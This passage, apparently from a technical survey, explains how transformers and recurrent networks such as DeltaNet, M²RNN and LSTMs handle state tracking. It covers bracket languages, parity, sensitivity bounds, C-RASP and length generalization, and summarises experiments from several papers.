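| Diagonal, no negative entries | Mamba | Simple overwrites, but not parity | Cannot compose permutations |
| One reflection per symbol | DeltaNet with doubled β | Swaps among any fixed number of objects | Slightly slower training |
| Several reflections | DeltaProduct | Any permutation of five objects, with four reflections | Time grows with the number of reflections |
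| One entry per column | PD-SSM | Any automaton | Memory for producing the matrices |
| Unrestricted matrix | Modified S4 model | Any automaton | Very expensive, and products can grow or vanish |
| Non-linear | LSTM | Any automaton | No parallel scan over the text |

For each symbol, DeltaProduct runs DeltaNet's recurrence once per reflection and keeps only the last result. With four reflections per symbol, a list of 128 permutations takes 512 recurrent steps.

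Numerical stability also limits the choice of matrix. If a matrix stretches some direction by 1% at every step, the state grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. As long as β stays between 0 and 2, a matrix of DeltaNet's form never lengthens a vector, and neither does a product of such matrices, but they can still shrink one. If a trained network multiplies the difference between two values by −0.99 instead of −1 each time it swaps them, only 37% of that difference is left after 100 swaps. A layer whose form permits exact tracking can therefore still fail on long lists.

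None of these changes solves recall. Remembering an arbitrary list of a million bits takes a million bits of memory, while a recurrent state has a fixed size. When Merrill and colleagues tested a DeltaNet-type network on looking up one bit in a list of 128, it was right 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A transformer was nearly perfect because it keeps the whole list. But keeping everything takes much more memory. After about 32,000 symbols, a standard attention layer in their 7-billion-parameter configuration stores 512 mebibytes, compared with about one for the recurrent layer.

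Merrill and colleagues also proved that a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers can do more than either kind alone. A hybrid of fixed depth can solve every problem in NC1 if the input ends with enough blank symbols to provide working space. The attention layers translate the problem into Barrington's list of swaps, and the recurrent layers compose the swaps.

### Whether better state tracking makes a better language model

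Networks with more expressive recurrences have often been better language models, but the evidence does not show that state tracking is the reason. Grazzi and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with and without negative eigenvalues. Overall performance was comparable, though DeltaNet predicted code and mathematics somewhat better with negative eigenvalues. In their code-trace paper, Siems and colleagues describe the gains so far on real-world tasks as modest.

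The largest controlled comparison is between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, a transformer. Both have 7 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Olmo Hybrid closely follows Olmo 3, but three quarters of its layers are Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet that also lets the state decay. Merrill and colleagues doubled β so that these layers can swap values.

The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35% fewer. Merrill and colleagues project from smaller models that a transformer needs about 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters, rising to 1.9 times at 70 billion.

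The benefits were uneven. After the main stage of training, the hybrid scored 27.0 on mathematics against 23.3 for Olmo 3, but 17.1 against 19.6 on code, where one would expect state tracking to matter most. After a second stage, it was also slightly ahead on code. On a test of finding information in 64,000-token texts, it scored 76.9 against 70.9 when both models used the same method to adapt to long inputs. After preference training with a recipe designed for Olmo 3, it was ahead on MMLU but scored only 10.1% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 23.5% for the transformer.

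Merrill and colleagues suggest that greater expressive power could help in general. If language modelling consists of many small skills, a network that can express more of them should learn them from less data. But their comparisons among smaller models are evidence against swaps being the skill that matters. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) on benchmark answers, in bits per byte of text, for models of about 1 billion parameters.

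| Model | Negative eigenvalues | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 and attention | No | 0.698 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | Yes | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | No | 0.674 |
| Gated DeltaNet and attention | Yes | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet and attention | No | 0.667 |

Removing negative eigenvalues made almost no difference here, though it had nearly eliminated the recurrent network's ability to track variables in the synthetic programs. Most of Gated DeltaNet's advantage over the transformer must therefore come from something else. Merrill and colleagues mention training stability as one possibility. They also leave open whether Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues can solve some NC1-complete problems in another way.

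Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, returned to non-linear recurrence. Their layer stores a matrix H and updates it in two steps:

Zₜ = tanh(Hₜ₋₁W + kₜvₜᵀ)

Hₜ = fₜHₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)Zₜ

The matrix W is the same at every step, while the vectors kₜ and vₜ and the number fₜ depend on the current symbol. The function tanh keeps every entry of Z between −1 and 1, so the state stays bounded. Gradients can still grow without limit, and the researchers had to cap them at every training step.

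The researchers trained several networks to compose sequences of 128 permutations of three objects, then tested them on sequences of up to 512. M²RNN stayed at least 99.5% accurate. A gated DeltaProduct network with two reflections was nearly perfect up to length 256 and then declined, although its architecture can represent an exact solution. A state that gradually shrinks would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not test whether that was the cause. They also did not test permutations of five objects.

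The networks that tracked state better were not always better language models. Mishra and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, about 1.1 billion of them active for each token, on 100 billion tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would match the model's uncertainty. On Wikipedia text, a hybrid of M²RNN and attention scored 13.00, one with Mamba-2 scored 13.10 and one with Gated DeltaNet scored 13.51. Mamba-2 has the weakest state tracking of the three recurrent layers, yet its hybrid scored better than the one with Gated DeltaNet and came within 0.1 of the one with M²RNN, the strongest.

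The size of the state mattered more. In models with 410 million parameters, a simple non-linear network with 1,360 numbers in its state had a perplexity of 33.5. Expanding the state to 86,016 numbers lowered this to 26.4, and adding the gate fₜ lowered it further to 23.0. Mishra and colleagues conclude that older recurrent networks fell behind mainly because their states were too small, not because they were non-linear.

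Replacing a single Gated DeltaNet layer with an M²RNN layer in the 40-layer hybrid lowered perplexity from 13.51 to 13.07 and raised the average score on a set of long-text tasks from 23.1 to 30.4. Training speed stayed within 6% of the original. The same replacement in the Mamba-2 hybrid lowered perplexity by only 0.09, and its long-text score fell from 18.8 to 13.1.

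## Brackets and counters, where memory must grow with the input

No finite automaton can check nested brackets, because a string can open any number of brackets before it closes one. A Dyck language is the set of correctly nested strings over a given number of bracket types. With two types, `([])` belongs to the language and `([)]` does not, because a closing bracket must match the most recent open bracket.

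### One number or a whole list

The memory needed follows from the Myhill–Nerode argument. With one bracket type, a history containing n opening brackets can have any depth (number of brackets still open) from 0 to n. Adding d closing brackets completes the string only if the depth is d, so the n + 1 depths form separate classes. Telling them apart takes log₂(n + 1) bits, or just under ten bits for n = 1,000.

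With k types of bracket, the predictor also needs a stack, which lists the types of the open brackets in order. There are kⁿ ways to write n opening brackets in a row, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets, so the predictor needs n log₂ k bits of memory. For two types and n = 1,000, that is 1,000 bits, a hundred times as much as for one type.

A few counters cannot hold such a list. If a counter moves by at most one per symbol, it has 2,001 possible values after 1,000 symbols, so three counters have about eight billion combinations and can store about 33 bits. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) explains that, in general, the number of configurations a counter machine can have grows only polynomially with the length of the input, while brackets of two or more types require exponentially many.

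The list is necessary because the order of the brackets matters. In the variant called Shuffle-Dyck, each type only has to balance separately, so `([)]` is allowed and one counter per type is enough. With two types and 1,000 opening brackets, there are 501,501 possible pairs of depths, which take 19 bits to store.

A next-symbol predictor needs the stack because the stack determines which symbols can follow:

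| Bracket types | State | Legal next symbols |
|---|---|---|
| One | Nothing open | `(` or the end |
| One | Depth 1 or more | `(` or `)` |
| Two | Nothing open | `(`, `[` or the end |
| Two | Last open bracket is `(` | `(`, `[` or `)` |
| Two | Last open bracket is `[` | `(`, `[` or `]` |

Each prediction depends only on the top of the stack, but closing brackets expose the items beneath it. Histories at depths 5 and 6 allow the same next symbols, and they differ only after five closing brackets, when only the first can end.

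These bounds are for the worst case. If each symbol in a random string is equally likely to open or close a bracket, but always opens one when none is open, the average depth after 1,000 symbols is only about 25. A test on such strings does little to check whether a model can meet the 1,000-bit requirement.

### Matching brackets in constant depth

Matching brackets requires unlimited memory, but it does not require circuits of growing depth. A circuit can first compute the nesting depth at every position by counting the opening and closing brackets up to there. It can then match each closing bracket that lowers the nesting depth to d with the latest earlier opening bracket that raised it to d + 1.

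| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `[` | `]` | `[` | `(` | `)` | `]` | `)` |
| Depth afterwards | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Partner's position | – | – | 2 | – | – | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In a string that begins `(()(())`, the bracket at position 7 lowers the depth from 2 to 1, so it closes the latest bracket that raised the depth to 2. Positions 2 and 4 both did so, which makes position 4 the match. The string is correct if the depth never goes below zero and ends at zero, and the brackets in every pair have the same type. To predict the next symbol, the circuit finds the latest opening bracket that raised the depth to its current value, which is the bracket at the top of the stack.

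Circuits with counting gates can compute all the depths in parallel, then compare all pairs of positions the same way, so the task is in TC0. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022) shows that even one bracket type is outside AC0, so the counting gates are necessary.

The method works because a bracket's type never affects the depth, and because each bracket's partner can be found without first matching any other bracket. But in a list of room swaps, you can't tell whose earlier swap to look up next until you find out where Ann came from.

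If at most D brackets can be open at once, only finitely many stacks are possible, and the task drops to AC0. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) classifies this bounded version as star-free, which corresponds to the aperiodic rung of the ladder described earlier. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a method for D = 2 that needs no counting. The method marks adjacent brackets that match, then marks the matching brackets that become adjacent once the first pairs are ignored. Each further level of nesting takes another round.

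| Task | Memory needed | Circuit class |
|---|---|---|
| Two bracket types, at most ten open | 11 bits | AC0 |
| Light switch | 1 bit | TC0, not AC0 |
| One bracket type, 1,000 opening brackets | 10 bits | TC0, not AC0 |
| Two bracket types, 1,000 opening brackets | 1,000 bits | TC0, not AC0 |
| Permutations of five objects | 6.9 bits | NC1-complete |

The amount of state a task needs and the depth of computation it needs are separate requirements, and a network can meet either one without the other. The bounded bracket task has 2,047 states but is easier for shallow circuits than the light switch, which has two. Unbounded brackets of two types need memory that grows with the input, yet constant depth is enough. Tracking permutations of five objects takes only seven bits of memory, but the depth must grow with the input unless TC0 equals NC1.

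Recurrent networks tend to be limited by memory, and transformers by depth. A recurrent state of 1,000 16-bit numbers holds 16,000 bits, so it cannot distinguish all possible stacks of 16,001 brackets. A transformer's memory grows with the input, but its depth does not.

### Recurrent networks as counters and small stacks

Whether a recurrent network can count depends on details of its update. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, compared the LSTM with the GRU, a similar network that many people treated as interchangeable with it. For a single number in the state, the updates are

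LSTM: cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜuₜ

GRU: hₜ = zₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ)uₜ

where f, i and z are gates between 0 and 1, and u is a proposed value between −1 and 1. If an LSTM sets both gates to 1 and u to +1 or −1, c goes up or down by one. The GRU takes a weighted average, so h can never leave the range from −1 to 1. It can count only by packing more and more values into that range.

The LSTM and the GRU were trained to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to n = 256. The GRU made mistakes within the training range, accepting strings with one b too many once n exceeded 38. Plots of the LSTM's activations showed individual values rising on each a and falling on each b, but not by exactly the same amount. If a counter rises by 0.99 on each a and falls by 0.98 on each b, it is off by a whole unit after 100 of each.

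With a fixed number of bits, the LSTM is a finite automaton too, so to count without limit, it needs a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input length. This matters little in practice, since an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number can count by ones to about 16.8 million.

Storing a stack is far more demanding. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that recurrent networks with arbitrary precision can simulate one. A single number can hold a stack of zeros and ones as a binary fraction. Halving the number makes room for a new digit, and doubling it brings the last digit back. But each stored bracket uses up some precision. Weiss and colleagues calculate that with a similar encoding, a 32-bit number runs out of precision after about 15 items.

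Human language seldom needs a deep stack, because clauses nested in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) therefore limits the depth to m. With k types of bracket, a network must distinguish kᵐ full stacks. If its state consists of d numbers of p bits each, it has 2ᵈᵖ possible states, so d must be at least m log₂ k / p. The paper constructs networks that come within a constant factor of this bound by dividing the state into m slots, one per open bracket. With 100,000 bracket types and a depth of three, its LSTM needs 150 numbers, while a standard construction with one number for each state of the automaton would need about 10²⁰.

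### Transformers that average and look up

For one bracket type, a single-layer transformer can predict the legal next symbols without computing the depth. In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) represent each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, and let attention weight all positions equally. The resulting average is the depth divided by the number of symbols so far. The legal next symbols depend only on whether the depth is zero, and the average is zero exactly when the depth is. The same method works for Shuffle-Dyck, with one average per bracket type.

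They trained small networks on Shuffle-Dyck strings with two bracket types and up to 50 symbols. The table gives the percentage of new strings for which the network correctly predicted the legal next symbols at every position.

| Network | Up to 50 symbols | 51–100 | 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer without position information | 100 | 100 | 93.0 |
| Transformer with absolute positions | 100 | 85.2 | 63.3 |
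| Transformer with relative positions | 100 | 51.6 | 3.8 |

In the transformer that generalised well, attention was spread evenly, and its output correlated at about 0.99 with the ratio of depth to length. Mamba's update can also count, but in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024), its accuracy on the same language fell from 100% on the shortest strings to 2.3% on the longest.

The averaging trick fails when the depth has a limit. The average is 1 after one, two or three opening brackets in a row, so the network cannot use it to detect when the limit has been reached. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers with position information did only somewhat better. With one bracket type and a maximum depth of two, these transformers had an accuracy of 74.6% at the training lengths and 3.1% on longer strings, while an LSTM was perfect. The limit moves the task from TC0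 to the smaller class AC0, but it made the task harder for these transformers to learn.

With several bracket types, the network also has to find the top of the stack. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) built a two-layer transformer that does this, closely following the circuit method. The first layer computes the same ratio and converts it to the depth, represented as a point on a circle so that equal depths match exactly. In the second layer, each position attends to the latest opening bracket with the same depth. The network can then allow the closing bracket of that type, and opening brackets if the depth is below the limit.

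This takes memory proportional to log k per position, compared with m log k for a recurrent network. The memory bound still applies to the transformer, because it keeps such a vector for every position and can look any of them up. Its numbers also need precision that grows with log n to tell positions apart. Yao and colleagues note that the construction extends to unlimited depth if the network also receives the input length, though they doubt that training would find it.

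In their experiments with eight bracket types and a maximum depth of ten, the way a transformer represented position affected how well it handled longer strings. All the two-layer versions learned strings of up to 700 symbols, but on strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols, only the version that received its position as a single steadily increasing number stayed close to perfect.

More recent experiments are less encouraging. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers on strings of up to 256 symbols. The models learned the tasks with one and two bracket types at every length when nesting depth was at most four, but only up to 64 symbols when depth was unlimited. The researchers then trained on at most 32 symbols and tested on up to 256, trying 27 combinations of model size and position encoding with five runs each. Only one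 run succeeded on any of these tasks. It was trained on one bracket type with unlimited depth and had no position encoding, like Bhattamishra and colleagues' best transformers.

The results for limited depth do not necessarily contradict those of Yao and colleagues, who measured average accuracy on closing brackets. Altabaa and colleagues counted a string as correct only if every position was right. A network that is right 99.9% of the time at each of 256 positions, with independent errors, would get only 77% of strings entirely right.

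### Looking for the stack inside a network

The two-layer construction suggests checking whether a trained transformer tracks the stack by seeing whether its second layer attends to the last open bracket. Researchers had found such patterns in 2020, but Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, found that they are not typical. They trained two-layer transformers on two bracket types with a maximum depth of four. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their attention patterns looked nothing like a stack. The patterns also differed between models trained from different random starting weights almost as much as random patterns do, by an average of 2.2 compared with 2.85.

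Wen and colleagues also proved that a transformer can predict correctly with completely even attention in its second layer. If the first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth, the second layer can add up the labels so that an opening bracket and its partner cancel. After `([](`, the square brackets cancel, and the sum contains only a round bracket at depth 1 and another at depth 2. These two brackets are the stack, and the small network after attention can read off the top one. The attention weights alone would show no structure, although the attention output contains the whole state.

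A transformer may make little use of information that a probe can read from its activations. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on 20 or more bracket types. The second layer put about 98% or more of its attention on the last open bracket, which is the top of the stack. Blocking that connection in the harder versions of the task lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random connection. A probe could also read the depth from the activations, but removing the directions the probe used had almost no effect.

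The depth may still have been useful, because further interventions suggested that the same directions help steer attention. Once attention has found the right bracket, its type is enough to choose the closing one. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) reported the opposite result from removing the depth direction. On Shuffle-Dyck, the share of fully correct strings fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions did no harm. On this task the answer depends directly on which depths are zero, and Singh removed the direction from the final vector, just before the network produced its output.

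Searching a single component can therefore miss the stack. The stack may be in a sum that is not visible in the attention weights, or it may be spread over many positions, so that no single vector contains more than the top. The compression test described earlier works wherever the stack is stored. Adding a complete group of brackets such as `(())` to the front of a string should leave the predictions unchanged. When Wen and colleagues penalised networks during training for changing their predictions in this way, the networks became more accurate on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, although they had trained on strings of fewer than 28.

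## Parity and the gap between expressing a function and learning it

Parity, the light-switch task, is to tell whether the number of ones in a string is odd. It lies in TC0, so the circuit limit on transformers does not rule it out, and researchers have built small transformers that compute it exactly. But transformers trained on parity seldom work on strings longer than those in their training data, and some never learn it at all, while older recurrent networks learn it easily.

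### A two-layer transformer for parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer that recognises parity at every length. An extra symbol at position 0 precedes the string, and the network gives its answer there. The vector at position i initially encodes the symbol, the fraction i/n, where n is the number of symbols including the extra one, and a number that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.

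1. In the first layer, attention weights all positions equally, which gives every position the averages k/n and 1/n.
2. The small network after attention computes [max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)]/n. This is 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else, so it marks the position whose number equals the count.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their outputs, s, is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even.

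For the string 01101, n is 6 and k is 3. The network marks position 3, which is odd, and answers yes.

When n is even, the size of s is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the two heads favour their positions. With c = 1, s is 0.042 in this example, which the output layer converts to a 51.1% probability of yes. At n = 1,000, the probability is only 50.00004%. The network still made no mistakes when Chiang and Cholak tested it on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. But in 16-bit half precision, s would round to zero once n exceeded about 7,000. This fits the earlier result that a transformer with a fixed number of bits cannot track the light switch at every length.

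The fraction i/n also makes the initial vectors depend on the length of the string. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes this dependence by using three layers.

### Why flipping one symbol barely changes the output

Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that low confidence of this kind is unavoidable under certain assumptions. If a network's attention scores always lie between −B and B, no position in an input of n symbols can get more than e²ᴮ/n of the attention. With B = 2 and 10,000 symbols, that limit is about 0.5%. Flipping one symbol therefore changes the average at any other position by at most an amount proportional to 1/n.

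This limit also applies to a second layer. It averages one vector that may have changed a lot and n − 1 vectors that have changed by about 1/n, so the result again changes by about 1/n. The same holds for any fixed number of layers, as long as the small networks between them magnify differences by at most a fixed factor.

Flipping one bit turns a string with an odd number of ones into a string with an even number. The network's outputs for the two strings must therefore get closer as the strings get longer. The network can still classify every string correctly, but its loss approaches 1 bit per string, the same as for guessing.

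Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, can restore the confidence. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so the output for a vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0) depends on the sign of s but not its size. Chiang and Cholak used this to make the loss arbitrarily small. In practice, software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so Hahn's bound still applies to long enough strings.

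The bound also covers a much simpler task, reporting whether the first symbol is 1. Chiang and Cholak's transformers learned this task, but those trained on strings of 10 symbols did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000, because the other symbols drew attention away from the first. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the string length fixed this. In their example, the first symbol then gets just over half of the attention at any length.

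Parity has no single symbol to focus on, and Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer to compute it. They first trained networks with the same number of layers and heads and the same position information as their own construction, then tried many other settings. To see why training failed, they varied the weight that computes k/n in their construction. If this weight is 0.2% too large, a string with 500 ones looks like a string with 501, and the answer is wrong. If it is 0.4% too large, the answer is right again. The loss therefore rises and falls rapidly as the weight changes, so the local slope that gradient descent follows is not a useful guide unless training starts almost exactly at the solution.

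### Parity and majority compared

Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that this fragility extends beyond one construction. They measure average sensitivity, the number of single-symbol flips that would change the answer, averaged over all strings of a given length.

For parity, flipping any of the n symbols changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is n. Majority, which is true when more than half of the symbols are ones, also depends on the whole string, but flipping a symbol changes the answer only if the other symbols are evenly split. This happens with probability about 0.8/√n, so majority's average sensitivity is about 0.8√n.

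Hahn and Rofin showed that a transformer has to pay for sensitivity with large weights or with strong magnification in layer normalisation:

C × M ≥ S/√(n log n) − H/n

Here S is the average sensitivity, H is the number of attention heads, C depends on the size of the weights, and M is the average square of the magnification across all layers. The table gives S and the first term on the right.

| Length n | S, parity | S, majority | S/√(n log n), parity | S/√(n log n), majority |
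|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.53 |
| 101 | 101 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 0.37 |
| 1,001 | 1,001 | 25 | 12 | 0.30 |
| 10,001 | 10,001 | 80 | 33 | 0.26 |

As inputs get longer, a network that computes parity needs weights, magnification, or both to grow without limit, while a network that computes majority can keep both fixed.

Strong magnification makes the network fragile. Hahn and Rofin's second theorem bounds the effect of moving every weight a tiny distance in a random direction. With answers coded as +1 and −1, the average squared change in a parity network's output is at least about 1 on long enough strings, however small the movement. Always answering 0 would give a squared error of 1, so the disturbed network has lost most of what it computed. The lower bound is S/n minus a term that is tiny in wide networks, so for majority it approaches 0 as n grows.

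A parity solution sits in a sharp minimum, a point where the loss is low but rises steeply on all sides. The minimum gets sharper as strings get longer. A network trained on strings of 40 symbols can be slightly off the exact solution and still answer correctly at that length, but the same error makes its answers wrong on much longer strings.

Hahn and Rofin checked this by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 symbols, with ten runs for each length and function. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for majority and two less sensitive functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-symbol parity, sharpness jumped at the moment the loss suddenly fell. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) traces the sharpness to the small network that turns a count into its parity. The network's output curves strongly because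 it has to oscillate as the count rises.

The theorems are about very long strings and do not give the length at which the difficulty begins. They describe the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes. They also cover only transformers in which every position can attend to the whole string, whereas in most language models a position cannot attend to later ones.

The argument also applies to the room swaps. In any group, changing one element of a list always changes the product, so the word problem is as sensitive as possible. This holds for both addition modulo 60 and A5. Sensitivity therefore separates tasks that involve groups from aperiodic ones, but it doesn't distinguish solvable from non-solvable groups.

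### Which automata transformers learn at greater lengths

Low sensitivity is not enough for length generalization, which means correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. For example, if the input to the lamp with "on" and "off" buttons also contains symbols that do nothing, a random string's answer depends only on the last few symbols, yet trained transformers have trouble with longer strings.

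The most successful prediction so far comes from C-RASP, a small programming language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024. At each position, a C-RASP program can check the current symbol, count how many positions so far meet a condition, and test whether a weighted sum of such counts reaches a fixed number. Conditions can use the results of earlier tests.

Majority requires one test, whether there are more ones than zeros. The language (ab)*, which contains ab, abab and so on, requires slightly more. The number of a's so far minus the number of b's so far must always be 0 or 1, and must end at 0. A program can check the first condition by counting the positions that violate it and testing that the count is 0.

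Parity has no C-RASP program, because as a string of ones gets longer, every test in a program eventually stays true or stays false, while parity keeps alternating. The lamp has no C-RASP program either, because counts do not generally determine which button somebody pressed last.

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), Huang and colleagues proved that transformers generalize to longer inputs on every task with a C-RASP program. The proof uses an idealised form of training. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes it as one in which transformers trained on longer and longer strings must eventually settle on the same algorithm. A version of C-RASP that can also refer to positions covers transformers with position encodings.

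The converse, that transformers fail on tasks without a C-RASP program, rests mainly on experiments. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) gives a reason to expect it. A transformer can represent such a task only if its size or weights grow with the input, so training that favours simple solutions will find one that works only at the training lengths. The tasks the paper discusses are all in TC0, but transformers still generalized better on those with C-RASP programs.

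Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell proposed a more pessimistic account in 2025. They proved that transformers with fixed precision throughout can recognise exactly the R-trivial languages, in which the automaton never returns to a state it has left. They also reported that trained transformers consistently failed to generalize on other languages. The R-trivial class includes the fire alarm but excludes (ab)*, because that automaton returns to its starting state after every ab.

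The two theories make different assumptions about arithmetic. C-RASP corresponds to transformers that use a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, where the sums are exact enough for counting. If attention also uses fixed precision, it can detect that something has happened but cannot count occurrences without limit. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* adds that the fixed-precision result depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. With ordinary left-to-right addition, such transformers can recognise some languages that are not R-trivial.

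### Two nearly identical languages

Until August 2026 nobody had a general method for deciding whether a finite automaton's language has a C-RASP program. Yang and colleagues found such a method and illustrated it with two languages. The language (ab + bbaa)*, which contains all strings made from the blocks ab and bbaa, has a program, but (ab + aabb)*, which uses aabb in place of bbaa, does not.

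In both languages, the number of a's minus the number of b's stays within a small range, but this difference does not fully determine the state. In the first language it is −1 both after the first b of bbaa and after bba, although the next symbol must be b in one case and a in the other. A second count separates them. It adds 1 for every b that takes the difference to −2 and subtracts 1 for every a that brings it back to 0. For ab followed by bbaa, the counts are:

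| Symbol | a | b | b | b | a | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's minus b's | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Second count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Where the difference is −1, the second count is 0 on the way down and 1 on the way up. It stays at 0 or 1 for strings of any length because the two events it counts always alternate.

In the second language, the difference is 1 both after the first a of a block and after aab, but another a is allowed only in the first case. The corresponding second count would add 1 whenever the difference reaches 2 and subtract 1 whenever it returns to 0. However, every ab block returns to 0 without reaching 2, so the count drifts downwards and stops distinguishing them. No other weights work, because an ab block can repeat any number of times and so must leave the count unchanged, and a count that meets this condition cannot distinguish the two cases.

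Yang and colleagues' method repeatedly looks for such bounded counts and uses them to split the states, until it has separated all the states or no useful count remains. They prove that the method always gives the right answer, in time polynomial in the size of the monoid. The languages that pass are those whose automata can be built as cascades of bracket checkers, each with one bracket type and limited depth. The bracket checkers replace the resets and simple groups of Krohn and Rhodes, since C-RASP can express neither.

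To test the theory, Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on 125 languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. The networks had to output the automaton's state after each symbol. The researchers removed position encodings and put a separator after every symbol, so that a network could not determine the state from the latest symbol alone.

| Language | R-trivial | C-RASP program | In TC0 | Longer strings |
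|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings that contain an a | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
| (ab)* | No | Yes | Yes | Success |
| (ab + bbaa)* | No | Yes | Yes | Success |
| (ab + aabb)* | No | No | Yes | Failure |
| Lamp with do-nothing symbols | No | No | Yes | Failure |
| Parity | No | No | Yes | Failure |

Across the whole set, networks again stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training length on languages with a C-RASP program, and deteriorated quickly on the others. This did not change with ten times as much training data, or with training on strings of up to 200 symbols from 50 more complicated languages.

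For each language, the researchers chose the network size and learning rate that did best on the longest test strings, and tried up to 1,000 random starts to find five runs that were perfect at the training lengths. The failures are more convincing because they occurred even with the best settings. The successes show what a transformer can learn under good conditions, but an ordinary training run may do worse.

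The results contradict the claim that transformers generalize only on R-trivial languages. Yang and colleagues point out that Li and Cotterell tested only three languages that have a C-RASP program but are not R-trivial, and that their networks classified whole strings instead of predicting each step.

But C-RASP can also overpredict generalization. Altabaa and colleagues' transformers almost never generalized on bracket tasks, even though Yang and colleagues' cascades are built from limited-depth brackets of one type. The guarantee applies as training strings grow ever longer, but it doesn't specify a sufficient length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account known but notes that several problems with it remain.

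### How much data a transformer needs

State tracking can be hard to learn even when the training and test strings have the same lengths. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many examples networks need in that case. Their main task was addition modulo m, which has m states, for m from 2 to 100. For each setting they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task, up to a limit of 16 million examples. The study took more than 200,000 training runs.

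The transformer had six layers and the LSTM had one. Some networks were trained on only the final answer, and others on the correct state after every symbol. The table shows how many examples the networks needed to learn parity on strings of mixed lengths up to the given maximum.

| Network | Labels | Up to 5 symbols | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Final answer | 37 | 549 | Not learned | Not learned |
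| LSTM | Final answer | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Transformer | Every state | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM | Every state | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The LSTM could learn from two strings because it applies the same update at every step, so one long string contains many examples of that update.

The gap between the transformer and the LSTM widened as the number of states grew. With strings of up to five symbols and every state labelled, the transformer needed 27 examples for 2 states and 8 million for 100, while the LSTM needed 4 and 13,300. With strings of up to 30 symbols, the transformer failed whenever there were more than 2 states, while the LSTM learned all 100 states from 28,500 examples.

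Lack of depth does not explain this, since a parallel scan of 30 symbols takes only five rounds and the transformer had six layers.

A better explanation is that the transformer learns each length separately. For addition modulo 5 with every state labelled, it needed 9,200 examples when all strings had 20 symbols, but 2 million when lengths ranged from 2 to 20. If no shorter length needs more than 9,200, 19 separate networks, one for each length, could learn the task from fewer than 175,000 examples in total.

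Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this directly with a sharing factor, which is the total number of examples that separate networks need to learn each length, divided by the number that one network needs to learn all the lengths. A factor well above 1 means that learning one length helps with the others. The factor was well above 1 for the recurrent networks with either kind of label, and about 1 or lower for the transformer. They found the same pattern for permutations of five objects.

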